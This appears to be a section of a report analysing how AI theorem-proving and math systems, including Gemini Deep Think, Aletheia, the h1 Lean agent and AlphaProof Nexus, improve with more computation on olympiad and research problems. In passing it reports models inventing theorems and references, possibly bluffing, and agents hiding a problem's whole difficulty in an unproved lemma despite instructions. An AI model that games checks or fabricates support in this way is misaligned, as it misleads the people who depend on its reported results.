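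Older models may also be more capable than their announced results suggest. After OpenAI's August announcement, the mathematician Levent Alpöge gave the same ten problems to Anthropic's Claude Fable, with a generic prompt and no internet access. It solved five within a day, according to thezvi. Epoch's Elliot Glazer took this as support for his suspicion that Astra was not a step change over GPT-5.6 Sol, and that OpenAI had made a concerted effort to get results from Astra. Some of the August successes may therefore have come from someone trying a model on the right problem.

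Alpöge tested Fable on ten problems that Astra had solved. This favoured Fable because he already knew that an AI could solve them all. On Bloom's list, where nobody knew which conjectures were solvable, Fable 5 solved none. But the selection was also unfair to Fable, because it excluded problems that Astra had not solved and Fable might have.

The First Proof project tests models on research problems whose solutions are known but unpublished. First Proof (2026) reports that Astra answered seven of ten problems correctly in October for a total of $36. ProofCouncil, a harness built on Astra, answered nine for $1,888. On the previous batch, the OpenAI model then in use answered five for $117, and ProofCouncil answered seven for $3,200.

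| System | Previous batch | October 2026 batch |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI model alone | 5 of 10, $117 | 7 of 10, $36 |
| ProofCouncil | 7 of 10, $3,200 | 9 of 10, $1,888 |

In each batch, ProofCouncil solved two more problems than the model alone, at 27 times the cost in the first batch and 52 times in the second. The model alone also solved two more problems in the second batch than in the first, while its cost fell by more than two-thirds. In October, Astra alone matched ProofCouncil's score from the previous batch at about one-ninetieth of the cost.

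These gains are small enough to be partly luck, and the new problems in each batch may have differed in difficulty. ProofCouncil also changes how the model works, not just how much is spent. Still, as with FrontierMath Erdős, waiting for a better model was much cheaper than buying the same improvement with more computation.

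## Google DeepMind's systems on olympiad and PhD-level problems

Google DeepMind tested its Gemini Deep Think system on olympiad problems and PhD-level exercises with increasing amounts of computation. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh et al., 2026) reports that scores rose on both sets but levelled off much lower on the PhD-level exercises.

### The two sets and the unit of computation

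The olympiad set, IMO-ProofBench Advanced, has 30 problems similar in style and difficulty to IMO problems. The other set, FutureMath Basic, is an internal Google collection. In one published example, from statistical physics, the task is to find the largest value of a parameter at which a certain formula holds. The answer is a short expression, and the sample solution cites a 1982 article for one of its key facts. Exercises like this test whether a system knows advanced theory and can apply it. They are further from open research than the Erdős conjectures, and probably closer to the middle tier of FrontierMath.

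Human experts graded the solutions. On the olympiad set they gave partial credit, as IMO coordinators do.

Deep Think explores several ideas in parallel before it returns one answer, which let Feng and colleagues vary its computation over a wide range. They state budgets as powers of two, in relative units that can't be converted into the tokens or dollars used in other studies. Deep Think made one attempt per problem at each budget, without tools. The single attempt was meant to avoid cherry-picking, but it also makes every point on the curves depend partly on luck. The scores are comparable to pass@1, because Deep Think had to choose one answer without seeing the answer key.

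### Reading the two curves

Google published the results as charts. *Accelerating Mathematical and Scientific Discovery with Gemini Deep Think* (Luong and Mirrokni, 2026) describes them in enough detail to give approximate scores for the January 2026 version. The last row is for Aletheia, an agent built on Deep Think.

| | Olympiad problems | PhD-level exercises |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest budget | unclear (the scale starts at 30%) | 0% |
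| Larger budgets | steady rise | 30% early on, then ups and downs |
| Highest score | about 90% | about 38% |
| Aletheia | 95% | about 46% |

These readings are too coarse to estimate a reliable gain per doubling, but they show the general shape of the curves. Deep Think's best score on the PhD-level exercises was less than half its best on the olympiad problems, so if the PhD-level curve had reached its plateau, it did so at a much lower level.

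It is much less clear whether Deep Think's score on FutureMath Basic flattened at a smaller budget. Deep Think gained 30 of its 38 points early, which suggests that it did. But the score then fell, and since more computation should not normally make a system worse, the early peak was probably partly luck. The score was also highest at the end of the curve, where a plateau would be flat. If FutureMath Basic is about as small as the olympiad set, the last eight points amount to two or three exercises.

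Google's accounts of this chart differ. Feng and colleagues write that performance saturated, and conclude that more computation alone would not be enough for research mathematics. Luong and Mirrokni present the same results as evidence that the scaling law "continues to hold" on PhD-level problems. A noisy curve that rises slowly could support either description.

The olympiad results include the older version of Deep Think that won gold at the 2025 IMO. Its scores rose as computation grew by orders of magnitude, then levelled off, with a best published score of 65.7%. The January version matched that score with about a hundredth of the computation and went on to reach about 90%. The older version's plateau was therefore a limit of that model, since a better-trained one passed it on the same problems. The PhD-level chart includes only the January version, so it doesn't show whether better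 training would also raise the plateau on those problems.

The January version used 2⁷ units of computation to solve a variant of problem 3 from the 2024 IMO, with a small mistake, and 2⁸ to solve a variant of problem 5. On problem 6 from 2025, which the older version had barely started even at extreme budgets, it used 2¹² units and found the right construction. However, it relied on a theorem that probably doesn't exist, and experts thought the attempt deserved one to three points out of seven. When the researchers then told it to rewrite the solution with elementary methods, it produced a correct proof with 2⁸ units, a sixteenth of the first budget. Feng and colleagues caution that the model may have seen the 2024 problems in training, and that the 2025 ones had been public for six months.

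### Why a nearly full score has to flatten

A system that scores 90% can gain at most ten more points, however capable it is. If each doubling of the budget multiplies the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by 1.5, the number of points gained per doubling depends on the starting score.

| Score before the doubling | Score after | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 7.3% | 2.3 points |
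| 38% | 47.9% | 9.9 points |
| 66% | 74.4% | 8.4 points |
| 90% | 93.1% | 3.1 points |

Near 90%, a score curve flattens in percentage points even when the system improves as fast as before, so olympiad problems appear to saturate sooner than they do. This flattening can't explain a plateau at 38%, where the same improvement would add almost ten points.

Faulty exercises could explain one, as they partly did on the original FrontierMath, and outsiders can't check a private set. But experts judged more than 82% of Aletheia's answers on FutureMath Basic to be correct. If Aletheia answered faulty exercises as often as sound ones, and graders marked every answer to a faulty exercise wrong, at most 18% of the set was faulty. The true share could be higher if Aletheia tended to give up on faulty exercises. Experts who read a whole solution are also more likely than a program to notice a wrong reference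 answer.

The lack of tools is a more likely cause. Olympiad solutions need only standard school theorems, which a model can easily recall, while a PhD-level exercise may depend on a specialised result. Feng and colleagues found that models without search often invented papers to support their proofs. Experts who assessed Deep Think also blamed mistakes and hallucinations for its trouble with longer arguments. Some of the gap between 38% and 90% may therefore come from the system working from memory, and the curve might have levelled off higher with search.

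### Aletheia and plain extra thinking

Aletheia has a generator, a verifier and a reviser. The generator proposes a solution, and the verifier checks it in ordinary language. The reviser corrects any small faults the verifier finds, but if a fault is fatal, the generator starts again. The loop runs until the verifier approves a solution or the number of attempts reaches a limit.

Feng and colleagues noticed that the model could find flaws in a finished solution that it had overlooked while writing it. They suggest that training may encourage the model to bluff, or that a long train of thought may make a wrong conclusion look well supported. In either case, a separate check would remove the error more reliably than longer thinking.

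On both the olympiad problems and FutureMath Basic, Aletheia scored higher than Deep Think did at any budget, including budgets larger than Aletheia's own. The olympiad comparison is fairer because Aletheia had no internet access there, but a five-point lead on 30 problems amounts to only a problem and a half. On FutureMath Basic, Aletheia used a search tool to solve at least one exercise, while Deep Think had no tools, so Aletheia's eight-point lead there may come as much from search as from checking.

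Feng and colleagues also compared Deep Think and Aletheia on Erdős problems, using the same base model for both. Deep Think solved 8 of 13 problems that Aletheia had solved, using about twice the computation. But the researchers chose those 13 because Aletheia had solved them, and a second run of Aletheia would probably have missed some too. GPT-5 Pro's second run on FrontierMath Tier 4 solved only four of the six problems its first run had solved, a similar proportion.

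Aletheia's advantage over Deep Think on these 13 problems was mostly in finding existing solutions in the literature. Deep Think failed four of the five problems for which Aletheia had found a published solution, but solved seven of the eight for which Aletheia had worked out its own argument.

The two systems differed more on the mathematics behind five research papers to which Aletheia had contributed, though these cases have the same selection problem. With similar total computation, Deep Think reproduced Aletheia's contribution to three of the papers. It failed all three prompts for the paper on certain constants in arithmetic geometry, whose mathematics came entirely from Aletheia. Larger budgets had clearly helped, however, on the simpler calculation from which that paper grew. At first no model could do the calculation, but models made more partial progress with more computation until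 the 2025 version of Deep Think got it right.

### Six of ten on First Proof

In February 2026, Google ran Aletheia on the first batch of ten First Proof questions. In *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) had chosen questions with proofs of about five pages or less because of the limits of AI systems at the time, and most were lemmas for larger papers. They did not consider the set a benchmark, since it was small and had no formal grading scheme. *First Proof Second Batch* (2026) describes the more formal test that followed, which included ChatGPT 5.5 Pro.

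*Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously* (Feng, Jung and colleagues, 2026) reports that Aletheia solved six of the ten problems. That figure combines two runs with different base models, one of which solved four problems and the other five. Experts chose the better solution to each problem, so the result is closer to pass@2 than to what a user without expert help would get. One of the six solutions is disputed, because two of seven experts thought the proof of problem 8 lacked necessary detail.

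Neither run returned a solution to the other four problems, but other AI systems produced proofs of at least two of them. Experts accepted an internal OpenAI model's proofs of problems 4 and 6, although OpenAI had given the model some human guidance. Researchers at the software company Cursor also used AI to produce a proof of problem 6, without such guidance.

Google reported the computation used for each First Proof answer as a multiple of what Aletheia had used to solve Erdős problem 1051, and every answer took more. Problem 7 took about ten times the largest earlier amount, because the generator needed far more computation to produce a candidate and the verifier sent candidates back more often. It was also the only one of the ten problems that a book had listed as open, and Google considered Aletheia's proof good enough to publish, so a very large budget was useful at least on this problem.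 The multiples cover only problems with an answer, so they leave out the computation Aletheia used on the four it failed.

Two researchers got a solution to Problem 10 from the public version of Deep Think by sampling several outputs and combining the best parts. The solution was as efficient as Aletheia's best and took much less compute to produce.

### How far the verifier can be trusted

A loop that stops when a verifier approves a proof can use a large budget well only if the verifier is reliable. If the verifier accepts a wrong proof, the run ends and any remaining budget goes unused. Aletheia's results suggest that this error is more common on harder mathematics.

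| Problem set | Problems answered | Accuracy of the answers |
|---|---|---|
| IMO-ProofBench Advanced | 29 of 30 | 98% |
| FutureMath Basic | fewer than 60% | over 82% |
| First Proof, first run | 6 of 10 | 4 of 6 |
| First Proof, second run | 6 of 10 | 5 of 6 |
| Open Erdős problems | 212 of 700 | 32% of the 200 that experts could judge |

The Erdős run used an older and weaker base model, which accounts for some of the drop. Of the 200 answers experts could judge, 137 were fundamentally flawed. Another 50 were technically correct but answered a question Erdős had not meant to ask, often a trivial one. Only 13 solved the intended problem. More computation is unlikely to help once the verifier has accepted an easier reading of the question.

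Aletheia's first attempt at First Proof problem 7 made a subtle error: it used a rule for multiplying a topological quantity without checking that the rule applied. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) also treats this proof as invalid and the second run's as valid. To test whether an AI checker could find the real flaw, its researchers had to cut the first proof down and spell out an assumption that specialists take for granted. Otherwise, the checker was likely to object to the missing assumption.

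Unreliable checking may plausibly make returns run out sooner on research problems than on olympiad problems. This would not apply to formal proofs, which Lean's kernel checks.

### Riemann-Bench and the difference between level and slope

In *RIEMANN-BENCH*, Garre, Knutsen and colleagues (2026) found an even wider gap between olympiad and research-level scores. They tested seven models on 25 private problems that had often taken their authors weeks to solve. Before a problem entered the set, two experts had to solve it without seeing the author's solution. Each model attempted every problem 100 times, with Python, search and no limit on tokens.

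Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest pass@1, at 6%, while GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 2%. Garre and colleagues report that the same models or close variants had near-perfect scores on the AIME and gold-medal results on IMO problems. Those models are several generations old, and GPT-6.1 Sol has since solved every problem in the corrected FrontierMath Tier 4.

A low score on a single attempt does not show how much additional attempts would help. The table compares two hypothetical systems that both average 6% on 25 problems. The first has a 6% chance of solving each problem, while the second has a 75% chance of solving each of two problems and no chance of solving the other 23.

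| Attempts (N) | Pass@N, 6% chance on every problem | Pass@N, two solvable problems |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 6% |
| 8 | 39% | 8% |
| 32 | 86% | 8% |
| 100 | 99.8% | 8% |

With 100 runs per problem, Garre and colleagues could calculate which of the two the real models resemble more, but their results table lists only pass@1.

They describe one failure in detail. On a problem about classifying algebraic objects called modules, a model replaced the theory in the question with an unrelated one, then invented a theorem and a reference to support it. Its answer, 2²⁹⁹, was wrong by orders of magnitude. Garre and colleagues saw the same pattern on other problems. A new attempt helps with such an error only if the model sometimes starts from the right theory, and a longer attempt helps only if the model reconsiders its starting point.

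## The h1 proving agent on competition and research problems

A longer attempt can recover from a bad start only if the harness keeps the model working and lets it change course. *h1* (Moalla, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple harness built to do this. Its results, published in October 2026, cover Lean problems from student competitions, graduate mathematics and open research. The method stayed largely the same, so differences in score come mainly from the problems, the models and the budgets.

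### A loop of drafting, checking and reflecting

The model starts with a Lean file that states a theorem and leaves the proof blank. On each turn, it can edit the file, search Lean's mathematics library or test a fragment of code. Lean compiles the file after every edit and returns any errors and unproved goals. When the model submits the file, SafeVerify checks the proof. If the proof fails, or the model runs out of turns, a separate model call summarises the verified progress and the dead ends. The next iteration starts from this summary, the working file and the checker's feedback.

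Moalla and colleagues do not limit the number of iterations. In the prompt, they tell the model that its compute is effectively unlimited and that it must not give up just because a problem is open. The actual limit is usually a dollar amount per problem, calculated from token counts and public prices. They also stopped runs when further spending seemed unreasonable or when Lean kept failing, so a curve may end before it plateaus.

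h1 runs a long attempt as a chain of short sessions. With Gemini 3.1 Pro on the graduate algebra set FATE-X, it solved 65 of 100 problems when it wrote a summary every ten turns, compared with 39 when it wrote one after every turn and 52 when it wrote one every 200 turns. Frequent summaries lose useful context, while very long sessions seem to make the model less productive.

### Scores from competitions to open problems

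| Set | Type of problem | Model | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| PutnamBench | Undergraduate competition | GPT-5.5 | 670 of 672 |
| IMO 2026 | School olympiad | GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 of 6 |
| FATE-X | Advanced algebra | GPT-5.6 Sol | 90 of 100 |
| Formal Conjectures, solved set | Research results and supporting facts | GPT-5.6 Sol | 78 of 100 |
| FormalQualBench | Graduate-level theorems | GPT-5.6 Sol | 14 of 23 |

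*PutnamBench* (2024) uses problems translated into Lean by hand. According to *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving* (2026), popular open-source provers had solved none of FATE-X, the hardest of the three levels of *FATE* (2025).

The Formal Conjectures score measures research ability less directly than the name suggests, because only 50 of the 100 statements in the solved set are research results. Another 34 are simple checks of definitions, nine are basic facts about new definitions and seven are textbook results. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes the full collection of 7,559 Lean statements, from which the 100 were randomly sampled. Given its overall score, h1 must have proved at least 28 of the research results, so its score on them is between 56% and 100%. An audit also found that four statements in the set are unprovable as written, which limits the overall score to 96%.

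GPT-5.6 Sol scored 29% on this set when it had to write each proof in one go, without running Lean. The increase to 78% reflects both a much larger budget and the ability to find and correct errors.

h1 also settled eight of 236 statements listed as open, or 3.4%. One result establishes the existence of a quantum state of nine ten-level particles in which every group of four is maximally entangled with the rest. Another proves one of Peter Bala's divisibility conjectures from the OEIS. Two of the eight are variants of Erdős problems.

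In a sample of 100 statements labeled "open" in the same collection, the maintainers later found three that mathematicians had already settled. Some of the statements h1 attempted were also wrong. Moalla and colleagues had to correct two conjectures about graphs before h1 proved them. A version of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture omitted a standard condition, so badly behaved spaces were counterexamples. In other cases, the model could choose an answer that made the statement trivial. Moalla and colleagues excluded such proofs, which an automatic score would have counted.

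### What extra spending bought

PutnamBench has the clearest budget figures. The last column, calculated from the published averages, gives the cost per additional problem solved compared with the previous row.

| Model | Solved (of 672) | Average spending per problem | Cost per additional solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 588 (87.5%) | $5.28 | $6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 642 (95.5%) | $6.63 | $17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 670 (99.7%) | $9.17 | $61 |
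| GPT-5.5, with extra attempts | 672 (100%) | $17.86 | $2,920 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 467 (69.5%) | $0.40 | $0.58 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 508 (75.6%) | $0.46 | $1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 554 (82.4%) | $0.69 | $3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 598 (89.0%) | $1.08 | $6 |

GPT-5.5's score stopped rising because there were no problems left for it to solve. DeepSeek V4 Flash, a cheaper and weaker model, was still improving on the same problems at the end of its curve, where the last 57% increase in spending added 6.5 points. The budget at which PutnamBench saturates therefore depends on the model as well as the problems.

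GPT-5.5 failed on two problems, one of them partly because of an error in PutnamBench's problem statement. After PutnamBench corrected the statement of that problem, from 2013, seven of eight new attempts succeeded. On the other problem, from 2021, one of eight succeeded.

On FormalQualBench, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 11 of 23 problems within the official four-hour limit and 14 without a limit. If both results come from the same run, as the recorded times suggest, the three later proofs took about six and a half hours and $90 each. The first 11 cost an average of $9 each. Claude Opus 4.7 solved eight problems within the limit and nine without it.

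More spending did not always help. Eleven attempts with Opus 4.7 failed to prove a FormalQualBench theorem about permutation groups, taking 255 hours and costing $6,000 in total. GPT-5.6 Sol proved it, and the 14 successful proofs from that run cost about $370 in total.

AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's specialised prover, was also tested on the solved Formal Conjectures set at different budgets. Averaged over ten runs, it scored 43.1% with 1,000 search steps per problem and 48.7% with 16,000, a gain of about 1.4 points per doubling. AlphaProof was still improving at the larger budget, but a few more doublings at that rate would have left it far below h1's 78%.

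A higher effort setting doesn't always mean a larger reasoning budget, at least when the model can keep trying until a proof passes. On 100 PutnamBench problems, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 89 at low effort, at an average cost of $20.63 per problem, and 99 at high effort, at $5.34 per problem. At high effort, it reasoned longer before each edit but needed far fewer edits and checks.

### Extending one attempt or running several

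Moalla and colleagues also tested whether one long attempt can replace several shorter ones on open problems. They used six Erdős problems that AlphaProof Nexus, the Google DeepMind system that also attempted the OEIS conjectures, had solved with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Tsoukalas and colleagues had compared the full system with a basic agent on these problems, but they tested each number of attempts at only one budget, so their results didn't show whether a single longer attempt would have done as well as several.

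h1 made 16 attempts at each problem with the same model and no internet access. The table averages the success rates on all six problems. These are the final results and do not compare the systems at equal cost.

| Attempts per problem | h1 | Basic agent | Full AlphaProof Nexus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | 36% | 72% |
| 3 | 80% | 63% | – |
| 6 | 83% | 76% | – |
| 10 | 83% | 82% | – |

All 16 attempts at problem 125 failed because Lean timed out, so the main cost comparison uses the other five problems. On those, a single long h1 attempt succeeded 82.5% of the time at an average cost of $138, including failed attempts. Running three attempts in parallel and stopping as soon as one succeeded cost $202 for at least the same success rate, so the single long attempt was about a third cheaper.

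The h1 agent also compared well with the older systems. Tsoukalas and colleagues report costs only for successful searches. With costs counted that way, one h1 attempt reached 82.5% for $121, three attempts by the basic agent reached 75% for $191, and one attempt by full AlphaProof Nexus reached 76% for $317.

Moalla and colleagues suggest this is because a model can abandon one approach and try another within a single attempt. In h1 it also keeps the lemmas it has proved and a record of what failed, which a fresh attempt would have to rediscover. This works only if the model keeps working on the problem. With a limit of $150 per attempt, one attempt with h1's detailed prompts did better on the six problems than six attempts with one-line prompts. The detailed prompts describe the tools and warn against giving up or cheating. The summarising model also has instructions not to pass on claims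 that a problem is impossible.

*A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving* had already found that revising one proof was more cost-effective than generating many proofs in one step each. The AISI study found a similar advantage for long runs on FrontierMath at smaller total budgets.

But the comparison favours long attempts. The published averages imply that h1 succeeded in 16, 16, 15, 13 and 6 of its 16 attempts at the five problems. On four of them, almost any attempt would succeed if it ran long enough, so extra attempts were mostly a waste of money. The hardest was probably problem 152. On that problem, ten short attempts reached 87.5% for $483. No smaller number of attempts tested had reached as much for that money. Six longer attempts reached 94.2% for $535.

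The single extended attempt's other advantage comes from running the repeated attempts in parallel. If every attempt succeeded after $100, one attempt would cost $100 and three in parallel would cost $300. Running attempts one at a time and stopping at the first success would also cost $100. The experiment therefore shows that extending one attempt can be cheaper than running three at once, but not that extending a failing attempt is better than stopping it and starting again.

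Repetition reached higher success rates at larger budgets. Moalla and colleagues conclude that the right balance between long attempts and repetition depends on the problem and is hard to set in advance.

### How much longer spending stays useful on research problems

Gemini 3.1 Pro provides the closest comparison between competition and research problems, because Moalla and colleagues ran it in h1 on both.

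| Set | Success rate | Average spending per problem |
|---|---|---|
| PutnamBench | 99.7% | $11 |
| IMO 2026 | 6 of 6 | $54 |
| Five open Erdős problems | 82.5% per attempt | $138 |

On PutnamBench, spending more than an average of $11 per problem brought almost no further gain. On the Erdős problems, spending was still useful at more than ten times that amount, which is evidence that extra spending keeps helping for longer on research problems. The Erdős figure is only about two and a half times the olympiad figure, though, and six IMO problems are too few to estimate that ratio well.

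Training data may explain part of the gap between PutnamBench and the IMO. Solutions to old Putnam problems are widely available, while the 2026 IMO took place after Gemini 3.1 Pro's release. The Erdős results are also unlikely to come from memorised proofs, because Tsoukalas and colleagues first found those proofs with the same model.

The choice of Erdős problems matters more. All six come from the nine that AlphaProof Nexus had already solved, out of 353 it tried, so Gemini 3.1 Pro was known to be able to solve them. If h1 spent $138 on each of the 353 and solved only the same nine, each solution would cost about $5,400, and probably more, since failures tend to run longer. The $138 figure shows how far spending remains useful on problems within the model's reach, but it is weak evidence about an open problem picked at random.

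An agent can use a large budget on a problem it cannot solve without getting any closer to a proof. When Tsoukalas and colleagues examined the best failed attempts by AlphaProof Nexus, they often found that the agent had left the whole difficulty in one unproved lemma that restated the original problem, despite instructions not to do this. Other attempts relied on theorems that the model had invented.

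Much of the reasoning budget for the graduate and solved research sets also goes to writing Lean rather than discovering mathematics. Mathematicians had already proved the FormalQualBench theorems and the research results in the solved Formal Conjectures set, so a model may know the proofs. The longest file h1 produced, a proof of the Borsuk–Ulam theorem in topology, has 7,124 lines. Late successes on these sets show that formalization can benefit from a large budget, but they don't show that finding new proofs would benefit as much.

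Formalization can also keep a score flat on a problem that current systems can solve. h1's score on Erdős problem 125 stayed at zero because Lean kept timing out, while full AlphaProof Nexus solved the problem in half of its attempts with the same language model. Spending more on h1 would not have helped without a fix to the Lean interface.
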